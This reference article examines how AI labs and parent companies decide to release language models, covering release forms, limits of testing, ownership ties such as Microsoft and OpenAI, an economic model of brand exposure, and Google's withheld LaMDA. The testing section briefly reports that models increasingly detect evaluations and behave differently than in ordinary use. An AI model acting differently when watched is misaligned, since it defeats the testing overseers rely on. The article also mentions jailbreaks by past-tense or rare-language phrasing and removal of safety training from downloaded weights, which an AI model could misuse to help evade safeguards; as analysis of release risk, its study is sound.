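# How parent companies and independent labs have released risky AI systems, from Tay to restricted models

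## How language models are released, tested and owned

A language model is released when people outside the company that built it can use it. Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within a day. Google later built a far more capable chatbot and kept it in-house, while OpenAI, a much smaller company, opened ChatGPT to everyone in November 2022. One hypothesis is that a company tolerates a risky release when failure would leave its main business unharmed, holds back when failure would hurt that business, and hurries when a rival threatens it. The companies have given other reasons for their decisions.

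The hypothesis depends on the difference between parent companies and independent labs. A parent company owns or runs an AI lab alongside other businesses, as Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. An independent lab mainly builds AI models and is not owned by a larger company, though a larger company may have invested in it.

### From text prediction to chatbot

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word (a "token"). Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this stage pre-training and its product a base model. A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, as if it were completing an exam paper.

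Further training turns a language model into a chatbot. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers. People then judge its outputs, and the developers adjust its weights to make the kinds of answer people preferred more likely. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developers build a product around the finished model, with a chat window, perhaps web search, and filters that block some inputs and outputs. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses ChatGPT as its example of such a system, in which a model (at first GPT-3.5) works with a content filter. A company can tighten the filter in an afternoon, without the additional training needed to change the model.

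Nobody writes the chatbot's behaviour down as rules that could be checked for mistakes. The feedback covers only the cases that the human judges happened to see, and it does not always carry over to others. Bengio and colleagues cite separate studies in which people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense or in a language rare in the training data.

Developers also cannot test every possible input. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10<sup>94</sup> different inputs of just 20 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to check. In a conversation, the input at each turn is the whole exchange so far, including the model's own earlier replies, so a test made of single questions never covers what the model receives after thirty turns. Some users will also try to make the model misbehave.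 The inputs a developer most needs to know about come from these users, who have every reason to try what the developer did not test.

### Forms of release

"Released" covers several different arrangements. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted the generative AI systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The table gives her levels and examples, with an added last column showing what the developer can take back.

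| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a paper and selected outputs | DeepMind's Gopher | Nothing to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens in steps, with time between them | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Only the steps not yet taken, if the weights are public |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT | Yes |
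| Cloud or API | A channel for requests from the customer's own software | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights, without every other component | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM | No |

Staged release differs from the other five forms because it describes a schedule, while they describe what people receive. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and the model ended up downloadable. Bengio and colleagues leave staging out of their version of the scale and split API access into sending requests to a model and fine-tuning it. A developer can also limit most of these forms to chosen people. Solaiman calls this gating and warns that it works poorly for downloads because researchers share files.

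The most important distinction for risk is between hosted or API access and downloadable weights. While a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor how people use it, limit the number of requests, cut off an account, patch the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes these controls and notes that none of them works on a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can retrain the model, remove its safety training and pass the result on without the developer's help or knowledge. Hosting sites can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but this does not stop someone who already has a copy.

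Developers have lost control of model weights through leaks. The start-up Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days into the hosted stage. The weights of Meta's language model Llama also leaked in 2023. Meta first fought to have them taken down. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), it then released the successor, Llama 2, as an open download on 18 July 2023.

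Hosted release is not fully reversible either. Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a language model it released in 2022, within three days of launch, after people pointed out that it could generate disinformation. But shutting down a demo does not remove screenshots or undo harm that users have already done with the output. Competitors can also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a technique known as distillation, and so copy some of its abilities without access to the weights.

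The scale does not measure how many people a release reaches. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a developer makes available from what people can practically use. Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running even a compressed version takes at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of about $200,000, not including servers. Using a closed model through a free chat window takes only a browser. For a company worried about public embarrassment, the closed model may well be more dangerous, even though the company can shut it off.

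Among the systems Solaiman charted in her survey, Google and DeepMind, both Alphabet companies, had the largest number of fully closed ones, while OpenAI most often restricted access without closing it off. The organisations at the open end were mostly small and founded on a principle of openness. This pattern fits the hypothesis that companies with more to lose release less, but it fits other explanations equally well. For example, the large companies also built the more powerful models, which might have called for more care whoever owned them. Solaiman also says her charts are not exhaustive.

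### What testing before release can find

Automated evaluations are the cheapest kind of test. The developer runs the model on a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results, so it is easy to compare models and repeat the test after every change. But a fixed set can miss serious faults. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals, so a company looking only at the scores would have missed the problem. More recently, models have increasingly detected signs that they are being tested and behaved differently than they do in ordinary use.

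Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly, to find its faults before users do. Human red-teamers can follow a hunch, change tactics mid-conversation and draw on expert knowledge, which a fixed set of questions can't do. Their findings depend heavily on who they are, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use, and some researchers doubt that the results are reproducible at all.

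A test that finds no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 50 testers hold 100 conversations each and never see a particular kind of failure. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, when *n* trials produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. In this case that is 0.06 per cent of conversations, or up to about 600 failures a day on a service with a million daily conversations. The rate could be higher still if the public talks to the model differently from the testers.

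Outside testers are independent and may have expertise that the developer lacks, but their access is limited. The developer usually decides which version they see, for how long, and whether they can test it without its filters. It also knows things about the training data and earlier safety problems that they do not. They can miss a fault because the developer changed the model after they finished testing.

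A limited trial gives the system to a small number of real users. It is the only one of these methods that shows what people do with the product, including uses that nobody at the company thought of. But invited users tend to be friendlier than the internet at large, and a small trial, like a small red team, has too few people to catch rare faults. Harms that build up slowly also take time to study. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

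Models with downloadable weights need a further kind of test because a stranger may have altered the version that causes harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that everything a developer does before such a release matters more because the release cannot be reversed. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them the way an attacker might. It reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. The test was sensible, but it covers only the attacks OpenAI thought of, using the methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when attack methods improve.

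### What "untested" usually means

Large developers rarely release a system with no testing at all, though critics of a launch often say they have. The critics usually turn out to mean that the testing was brief, that it was narrow, or that the testers could not stop the launch. Each failing calls for different evidence. The number of days between a model's completion and its release helps show whether testing was brief. Judging whether it was narrow requires knowing what the testers looked for, since a thorough check for help with biological weapons does not show whether the chatbot flatters unstable people. Whether testers could stop the launch depends on how the company is organised, and good test results can obscure this problem, since a company may run excellent evaluations after it has already announced the release date.

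Even after long, broad testing, someone must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues consider this arguably the hardest step in the process because it combines technical and moral judgement, and they argue that under European AI law neither the safety engineers nor their managers should settle the moral part alone. In practice, companies have mostly settled it themselves. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

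### Who could approve a launch

So the company's chain of command matters, and ownership determines where that chain ends. The table describes the labs as they were at the time of these releases. Except for OpenAI, the last column is inferred from ownership and does not describe internal procedures.

| Lab | Owner or main funders | Kind | Who could approve a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain and DeepMind (merged as Google DeepMind in 2023) | Alphabet, Google's parent | Parent company's labs | Google and Alphabet management |
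| Meta AI | Meta | Parent company's lab | Meta management |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit in control; Microsoft the largest investor | Independent, with heavy reliance on Microsoft | OpenAI's leadership, subject to its board |
| Anthropic | Founders, staff and outside investors, Google and Amazon among them | Independent | Its own management and board |
| Character.AI | Founders and venture investors | Independent | Its own management and board |
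| xAI (at the launch of Grok 4 in 2025) | Elon Musk and outside investors; combined with the social network X that year | Independent, though joined to a second business | Musk and xAI management |

OpenAI is hard to classify as either an independent lab or part of a parent company. The fullest public account of its ties to Microsoft is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by then: $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and a further undisclosed amount in October 2024. It was for years OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, and it held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. Microsoft invested the $10 billion two months after ChatGPT's launch, so its stake at the launch was far smaller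 than the figure people now quote. But the agreement in force at the launch gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 agreement dropped it.

On paper, OpenAI itself chose which models to build, and the nonprofit controlled day-to-day management. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reports that the board can also hold back a model even when the company's leadership has judged it safe. By 2025, OpenAI also had an internal Safety Advisory Group, which it describes as making recommendations to leadership (OpenAI, 2025), and a board committee that oversaw major releases.

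Microsoft's role nevertheless went beyond investing. In a policy statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board, with procedures dating from 2021, through which it and OpenAI reviewed the most capable models before their first release. GPT-4 went through this review.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without telling Microsoft beforehand, which a subsidiary would be unlikely to do. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him. Most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow him there, and by the evening of 21 November he had been reinstated and most of the board was leaving. This episode led the CMA to open its investigation. It concluded that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019, and a high level of it, but did not control the company. Microsoft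 accepted that it had material influence, but OpenAI initially told the regulator that Microsoft did not.

The hypothesis about risk depends on whose business a failure would damage, and Microsoft's is far larger than OpenAI's. Microsoft's revenue was about $245 billion in its 2024 financial year, while OpenAI's was about $3.5 billion in 2024. A disaster with ChatGPT could have cost Microsoft much of its investment in OpenAI without affecting sales of Windows or Office. But Microsoft also builds OpenAI's models into its own products, including the Bing search engine, Windows and Microsoft 365, and a failure in one of those would carry Microsoft's name. It therefore makes sense to count ChatGPT as an independent lab's release and Bing's chatbot as a parent company's, even when both run on much the same model.

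## Why a company's main business affects what it will release

A company with a new chatbot has to weigh what it might gain from a release against what a public failure would cost. If it sells other products, some of that cost may fall on them. One way to write the comparison is that the company releases when

*G* + *W* > *p*(*D* + *sV* + *kH*)

This rule is the reference's own illustration and does not come from any of the companies. The capital letters are amounts of money, and the small ones are fractions between 0 and 1:

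- *G* is what the company expects to gain from the release.
- *W* is what it would lose by waiting while a rival advances.
- *p* is the chance of a public failure.
- *D* is the loss on the product itself if it fails.
- *V* is the value of the core business (the activity that earns most of the company's profit), and *s* is the share of that value a failure would destroy. Together, *sV* is the company's exposure.
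- *H* is the harm to other people, and *k* is the share of it that the company would have to pay for.

### A worked example

In an invented example, *G* = 2, *p* = 0.3, *D* = 1, *V* = 100, *H* = 10 and *k* = 0.05, and *W* = 0 because the company sees no rival. If the company would lose 1 per cent of its core business in a failure, its expected loss is 0.3 × (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.75. This is less than its expected gain of 2, so it releases the system. If it would lose 10 per cent, its expected loss is 0.3 × (1 + 10 + 0.5) = 3.45, so it waits.

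Suppose a rival appears, and this second company would lose 3 by waiting. The left side of the rule rises to 5, so the company releases its chatbot, even though the chatbot is as likely to fail as before. A start-up with no core business expects to lose only 0.45 by releasing, so it releases even without a rival.

| Company | Gain plus cost of waiting | Its own expected loss | Decision | Expected loss if it paid for all the harm |
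|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, *s* = 0.01 | 2 | 0.75 | Releases | 3.6 |
| Large, *s* = 0.1 | 2 | 3.45 | Waits | 6.3 |
| Large, *s* = 0.1, with a rival | 5 | 3.45 | Releases | 6.3 |
| Start-up, *V* = 0 | 2 | 0.45 | Releases | 3.3 |

The last column sets *k* to 1, so that the company bears all the harm it does to other people. Every company would then wait, including the start-up and the one with a rival. But the column leaves out the benefits to users that the company cannot charge for, so it doesn't fully show what would be best for everyone. If those benefits exceeded 1.3, the start-up's release would be worthwhile even with all the harm counted. *W* is also a private loss. A rival gains most of what the company loses to it, so society has much less reason than the company to care about that loss.

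If better testing halved the chance of failure from 0.3 to 0.15, it would reduce the expected loss by 1.725 for the heavily exposed company and by 0.225 for the start-up. The exposed company therefore has nearly eight times as much reason to do that testing. The start-up would release even if failure were certain, because its total loss of 1.5 is less than its gain.

This example somewhat favors the hypothesis by giving every company the same *D*. A start-up with a single product could lose the entire company if that product failed. If its *D* is 10, its expected loss is 3.15, which is enough to make it wait. Its investors may see this differently, since a venture fund holds stakes in many start-ups and expects some to fail.

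*W* is a bigger problem because it can also depend on *V*. A company with a large core business has to protect it from rivals as well as from a failed release, so a large *V* can favour either a launch or a delay. In the example, the *W* of 3 could be an expected loss of 3 per cent of the core business to the rival. Anyone defending the hypothesis can then explain a delay by pointing to *sV* and a launch by pointing to *W*. Testing it requires evidence of the threat other than the launch itself, such as a loss of customers or alarm inside the company.

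Formal models have the same problem. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, includes a cost of delay but assumes that it varies by lab and release and can't be directly observed. The model therefore tests a range of costs to find where the leading lab has a real choice. Its figures for AI capabilities come from a panel of language models judging benchmark evidence. The model helps show how a decision could change with the cost of delay, but it doesn't measure what delay cost any company.

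### The economics behind the terms

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer does. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year and brings out a new product that earns 12 but displaces the old one. The monopolist gains only 2, while a newcomer with the same product could gain all 12. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it lowers *G* in the rule.

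In early 2023, chatbots threatened Google's profits from search. Fortune (2023) reported that an investor, Summerlin, thought Microsoft's investment in OpenAI could force Google to add AI to search at a loss. A language model cost much more to run than an ordinary search, and nobody knew how well advertising would work beside its answers. On Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), held for investors on the day it launched its Bing chatbot, an analyst mentioned a cost of a couple of cents per query and 10 billion searches a day. At two cents each, that would be about $73 billion a year, close to Alphabet's entire 2022 operating profit of $74.8 billion. Nobody was proposing to answer every search this way, and Microsoft expected the cost to fall. The expense also affected the two companies differently. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, called the extra business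 "net new" because each added user would add profit, whereas many of Google's chatbot users would already have been using its search engine.

So cost gives Google a reason to hold back even if its chatbot makes no embarrassing mistakes. Cost better explains why Google would not add a chatbot to every search than why it would not let the public try one, because a small trial costs little. The replacement effect also weakens once a rival is going to launch anyway, because holding back no longer protects the company's old profits.

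Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) puts more weight on misjudgement by established companies. A new technology often starts out worse by the standards of a company's best customers and brings in less profit, so a well-run company sensibly neglects it. By the time the technology has improved enough to take the main market, newcomers are ahead. A chatbot that makes up facts is a poor search engine, so people who run a good one might well dismiss it. In the rule's terms, Christensen's company underestimates *G* and *W*, whereas the company in the hypothesis sees the opportunity but fears for *sV*.

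Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company held back a product out of fear or neglect. Google built its own chatbot, but that doesn't rule out neglect, since some of the disk-drive makers Christensen studied had built prototypes of the drives that later displaced theirs. Managers' statements from the time are better evidence. Noam Shazeer, an engineer who left Google to co-found Character.AI, blamed brand risk, which is closer to fear than to neglect.

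Brand risk matters here only if a failure in one product hurts the company's others, which does happen. Mary Sullivan's 1990 study of car brands found that reports of one Audi model accelerating by itself also reduced demand for other Audis. Alphabet warned investors in its annual report for 2022 that products using AI could damage its brands and the demand for its products. Companies list nearly everything that could go wrong as a risk factor, so the warning is evidence that Alphabet recognised the danger, but not that it thought the danger was large.

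The damage should spread furthest between products that people trust for the same reason. People use a search engine because they expect it to lead them to correct information. If the same company's chatbot gives them false answers, they may start to doubt the search results too. They have much less reason to doubt the company's spreadsheet software. A company can also try to keep *s* down by giving the chatbot a different name or calling it an experiment, though this will help less if newspapers name the parent company in their headlines.

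The last term, *kH*, depends on the law and on how much money the company has. Liability should make companies consider the harm they do, because they must pay for it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explained why this fails when the party at fault cannot pay. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. He also gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

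In Shavell's model, when people are liable for any harm they cause, those with few enough assets take no care, and the others take more care the more they own. This problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which excuses anyone who took proper care. Because proper care then removes liability entirely instead of just making it less likely, it is worthwhile even for some people who could not cover the full loss. Voluntary insurance is not much of a remedy, because people with few assets have little reason to buy it. Much of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay.

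A start-up's *k* therefore falls as the possible harm grows. If the company is worth 5 and does harm of 1,000, it can pay for at most half a per cent of the harm. The same applies to large companies if the harm is large enough. Even Alphabet could not pay for a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars. Shavell (2005) considered requiring anyone who takes up a dangerous activity to have minimum assets or insurance first. This would stop some bad gambles, but it could also keep out small companies whose products are worth the risk.

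Even a rich company pays for harm only if someone can make it pay. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) draws on 1,901 AI incidents and compares incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to investors. The disclosures covered half of the matched incidents, and covered system failures far more often than harms to society. The results suggest that companies catch up on disclosure only where someone can hold them to account, which fits a low *k* for many social harms. But the study doesn't examine fines, lawsuits or share prices, so it can't show whether the undisclosed harms cost the companies nothing or the companies failed to report a real risk.

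### What a failure costs

*s* is harder to estimate. The usual method is an event study, which compares a company's share price around an event with the price expected from ordinary market movements. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies lost value. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness, so a search company whose chatbot makes things up is exposed to the most damaging kind. But small companies' shares fell more than large companies' did, which at first sight is the opposite of what the hypothesis requires.

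Share prices fall in percentages, but what a company stands to lose is an amount of money. If a failure takes 5 per cent off a company worth 2 and 1 per cent off a company worth 100, the large company still loses ten times as much. It should therefore be more cautious if the chatbot would bring both companies about the same profit. But if the large company would gain far more, because it can offer the chatbot to far more customers, it may have no more reason for caution than the small one. The small companies in the sample were also listed businesses, not start-ups with nothing else to protect.

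*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a much larger average abnormal loss, about 21 per cent, at five American companies after AI incidents. The rest of the industry lost 0.13 per cent over three days. With only five companies, one or two very bad cases could produce most of that average, so it is a poor guide to what a typical failure costs.

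Investors may also mark down a company's shares for the risk before anything goes wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examined American share prices around ChatGPT's launch. The study sorted companies by their existing scores for environmental, social and governance (ESG) management, used as a rough measure of how well a company handles social risk. Over about two weeks, the lowest-scoring fifth lost 2.9 per cent relative to expectations, while the highest-scoring fifth gained about 1 per cent. The difference was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and scores for privacy and data security were most strongly linked to returns.

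Option prices suggested that investors had become more worried about sudden large losses at the low-scoring companies. Analysts' profit forecasts did not change in the same way. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for holding these shares, rather than expecting lower profits. If that is right, a company answering to shareholders should give a rare, large loss more weight than the rule does, since the rule only multiplies the loss's size by its probability. However, the study covers businesses that use AI and excludes technology companies, so applying its findings to companies that build AI is a guess.

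None of these studies measures how much of its search business Google would have lost by releasing a bad chatbot, but the companies' accounts can show how much business was at stake.

### Search advertising at Microsoft and Google

The revenue and profit figures in the table come from Alphabet's annual report and Microsoft's *Annual Report 2022*. The market shares are Statcounter estimates reported in Windows Central's *Microsoft doesn't need to catch up to Google to make billions*.

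| | Alphabet, 2022 | Microsoft, year to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $282.8 billion | $198.3 billion |
| Revenue from search and related advertising | $162.5 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Share of total revenue | 57% | 5.8% |
| Operating profit of the whole company | $74.8 billion | $83.4 billion |
| Share of the search market, early 2023 | Almost 93% | Just over 3% |

The advertising figures don't cover exactly the same things, since Alphabet's includes advertisements in Gmail, Google Maps and its app store, and Microsoft's includes news advertising. Other measures put Microsoft's market share higher. In February 2023, Fortune reported an estimate of just under 10 per cent for desktop searches in the United States. These differences are small compared with the gap between the companies.

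Alphabet did not report the profit from search separately, but it reported a profit of $86.6 billion for Google Services, the division containing search, YouTube, the app store and hardware. That was more than Alphabet earned as a whole, because the cloud division and the newer businesses lost money. Microsoft's search advertising was in the least profitable of its three divisions, together with Windows and Xbox. The company's largest sources of revenue were cloud services and Office.

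Microsoft earned more operating profit than Alphabet, and its *V* in the rule was enormous. But its *s* was small, at least for failures that people would connect with search. It therefore resembles the first company in the worked example, while Google resembles the second. This is why the hypothesis is about exposure and not simply about size.

Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. If a failed chatbot had cost Microsoft a tenth of its own search and news advertising revenue, it would have lost about $1.2 billion a year, less than it could gain from a single point. Losing a tenth of its search advertising revenue would have cost Google about $16 billion a year, 14 times as much. A failed chatbot might have done far less damage to either company, and nobody outside them can say how much.

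Microsoft's executives described their position in much the same way. Hood called the company "a very small share player" in search and told analysts that a smaller competitor could keep experimenting and releasing features quickly. In *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important Work*, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told the journalist Jon Fortt, "I just have to earn one user at a time in incremental GM", meaning gross margin. Both were promoting a product launched that day and had reason to emphasize the opportunity. Their remarks are weaker evidence than the accounts, but they are what the hypothesis would predict.

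Independent evidence also suggested that *W* had risen for Google. Three days after the Bing launch, Fortune reported that Google had been on a "code red" since ChatGPT's release because the chatbot threatened its control of search. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public the following month.

The threat may have been smaller than it looked. By October 2023, according to Fortune, AI had brought Bing few gains in market share, and Nadella was testifying at Google's antitrust trial about Google's strong hold on people's habits, though it suited Microsoft for the court to believe this. But Google had to decide on Bard without knowing any of that. Its decision depended on its managers' estimate of *W* at the time, even if that estimate was wrong.

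### Other reasons for a large company to wait

Besides differing in exposure, large companies have more money than start-ups for a plaintiff to win. Alphabet held $113.8 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of 2022, so it could have paid damages that would have bankrupted most AI labs. In the worked example, even a company with no exposure would wait once *k* rose above about 0.57. A large company might hold back because it fears lawsuits rather than damage to its brand, and the delay would look the same from outside.

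Microsoft, like Google, was an attractive company to sue, yet it put a chatbot into its search engine before Google did. Fear of damages doesn't explain that difference very well, though it may partly explain why OpenAI moved before either of them.

Pressure from regulators is harder to rule out as a reason for Google's caution. Between 2017 and 2019 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion, €4.3 billion (which a court later cut to €4.1 billion) and €1.5 billion under competition law. The fines were not about faulty AI, but a company already under investigation can expect officials to look closely at whatever it launches next. Alphabet complained to investors that lesser-known competitors could interpret the law aggressively "without commensurate scrutiny", which is self-serving but plausible. Google's search business had the most to lose from a bad chatbot, and regulators were also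 watching it most closely. Google, unlike Microsoft, was defending its search business in court in 2023, so comparing the two companies is less help here.

A large company also has more people to review a launch. Alphabet had 190,234 employees at the end of 2022, including many who could find faults or raise objections. Their reviews should lower *p* and so make a release more attractive, but they take time. Reviewers may also have an incentive to delay, since they will probably be remembered more for approving a disaster than for holding up a success. A chatbot could therefore go unreleased for months even if nobody had decided that it endangered the core business.

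The hypothesis predicts that a company will delay products close to its core business longer than others, and will suddenly hurry when a rival threatens that business. If slow review alone caused the delays, an unimportant product should be delayed about as much as one close to the core business, and a rival's launch should make little difference. Comparing these predictions is still not a clean test, because senior managers can cut a review short when they are worried enough. In that case the review process explains the earlier delay, and *W* explains why it ended.

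The rule also assumes that companies care only about harm they have to pay for, but a lab's founders may not want to hurt people. We can allow for this by adding a further fraction to *k* for the harm they would count anyway. The start-up in the example would wait if its founders treated each dollar of harm to strangers as a loss of about 52 cents to themselves. That is a lot to expect of a business, but some founders say they started their AI labs because they were worried about the harm AI could do.

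OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is some evidence that worries about harm can affect when a lab releases a model. OpenAI had no core business to protect, and it gave the risk of misuse as its reason for the delay. It also had little revenue to gain from releasing the larger versions sooner. The effect of such worries is harder to predict at a lab with a profitable product and a competitor close behind. Its founders may believe that the competitor is less careful and will release something similar anyway. They could then decide that launching first is safer, so their concern about harm would lead them to release sooner.

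## Google's withheld chatbot and the start-up its makers founded

Google had a working chatbot nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the engineers behind it, wanted to release it to the public. Google refused, so they left and founded Character.AI, an independent lab that opened its own chatbot to everyone in September 2022.

### From Meena to LaMDA

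De Freitas started the first version, Meena, as a side project. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 2.6 billion weights, trained on 40 billion words of conversation from social media. Adiwardana is another of De Freitas's surnames. Human judges marked each reply on whether it made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They marked specificity because a bot that keeps answering "I don't know" makes sense most of the time. Meena averaged 79 per cent on the two marks, compared with 86 per cent for people and 56 per cent for the best of the other chatbots tested.

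The testers could talk about anything, but nobody asked them to provoke Meena, and a filter removed potentially offensive replies before the testers saw them. So the scores show that Meena could hold a conversation, but not how it would respond to hostile strangers. When Google announced Meena in January 2020, it said it would not offer a public demo for the time being because of difficulties with safety and bias.

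Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer (the design behind nearly all large language models), advised on Meena and then worked on its successor, LaMDA. LaMDA's largest version had 137 billion weights, about 50 times as many as Meena. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues published the test results in *LaMDA* in January 2022. De Freitas and Shazeer had already left Google, so a footnote marks their work as done "while at Google".

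To make LaMDA safer, the team paid workers to hold 8,000 conversations with it. Some were ordinary, some touched on sensitive subjects and some were deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Other workers judged whether each reply violated any of the team's safety objectives, such as avoiding harmful suggestions and unfair bias. The team trained LaMDA to predict these judgements, so that it could draft several replies, discard the ones it rated unsafe and send the best of the rest.

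The safety test used 1,458 turns held out from conversations in which people tried to make LaMDA misbehave. A reply passed if at least two of three judges cleared it on every safety objective. Increasing the model's size alone barely improved its safety score. The extra training improved it a great deal, but LaMDA still scored below the paid workers who wrote replies for comparison.

The other main test measured "groundedness", the share of replies making claims about the outside world that a known source could support. The team trained LaMDA to look things up before answering. In one example, LaMDA first wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although he was famous decades before her first solo exhibition. After two searches, it dropped the claim and mentioned her training in Japanese flower arrangement instead.

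With the help of search tools, LaMDA had sources for 73.2 per cent of its factual replies. People with the same tools did far better. This measure does not show whether the replies were true.

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that most of their testers could find common faults but not rare ones, and that the safety score did not capture harms that build up slowly, such as a user coming to depend on the chatbot. They also warned that people might treat such a system as a person. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA for the company and knew it was a program, said publicly that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him.

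### The refusals and the AI Test Kitchen

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that De Freitas and Shazeer had pressed Google to let outside researchers try the chatbot, to build it into Google Assistant and to offer a public demo. Executives turned them down, at least once because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asked them to stay and keep working on it, but did not promise to release it.

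In 2022, Google let some of the public use LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. It announced the app in May and began admitting small groups of people in the United States in August. Users could have LaMDA do three things: describe an imaginary place, break a goal into a list of steps, or chat about dogs. If a user changed the subject from dogs, LaMDA would try to return to it. Google had run rounds of adversarial testing beforehand and warned users that the replies could still be inaccurate or offensive.

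In this trial, Google restricted both who could use the model and what they could do with it. This was a sensible way to find faults without much risk, but it could teach Google very little about what people would do with an open chat window, which OpenAI gave them in November.

### Why Google waited

People inside and outside the company have given four reasons for the delay. The table shows whether each reason would also apply to a start-up with the same chatbot, and whether it would be a reason to refuse even a small trial. Both columns are inferences from the reasons given.

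| Reason | Who gave it | Would it stop a start-up? | Would it rule out a small trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the brand | Shazeer, after leaving | Much less likely | Possibly, if mistakes reached the newspapers |
| Risk to Google's reputation from wrong answers | Jeff Dean and Pichai, December 2022 | Much less likely | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Loss of search advertising | Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former head of Google's advertising business, December 2022 | No | No |
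| Quality and safety not good enough | Pichai, 2026 | Yes | Only if the faults were severe |

Shazeer said that large companies had "too much brand risk" to launch anything fun when he was already promoting a start-up whose selling point was that it could. A few weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Pichai and Dean, who ran Google's AI division, spoke at a staff meeting where employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, Dean replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong information and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Gizmodo, also drawing on CNBC, attributes the same argument to Pichai.

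Shazeer had left because of Dean and Pichai's caution, yet he gave almost the same reason for it as they did. Their word alone wouldn't settle much, because they were defending their own record, but he was unlikely to share that motive for getting the facts wrong.

According to The New York Times, Ramaswamy argued that people who get a perfect answer to every query have no reason to click on an advertisement. He knew the business well, though he had since founded a competing search engine without advertisements. If he was right, Google had reason to worry only about a chatbot that many people used instead of search, and more reason the better the chatbot was.

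Concern about advertising doesn't explain why Google refused a small trial, which would have been cheap to run and cost it almost no advertising revenue. Google also limited what people could talk about in the AI Test Kitchen. If it had been worried only about advertising, it could have limited the number of users and let them discuss anything.

Quality is much harder to separate from reputation, because LaMDA's mistakes were what put Google's reputation at risk. The test results partly support Pichai's later account, and Google had also cited safety when it announced Meena, long before it had a competitor's success to explain. But executives could not decide whether to release a chatbot from a groundedness score of 73 per cent alone. They also had to decide how good was good enough, and Dean said Google needed to be more careful than a small company would. His reasoning made the company's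 size a factor in the decision, along with the chatbot's quality.

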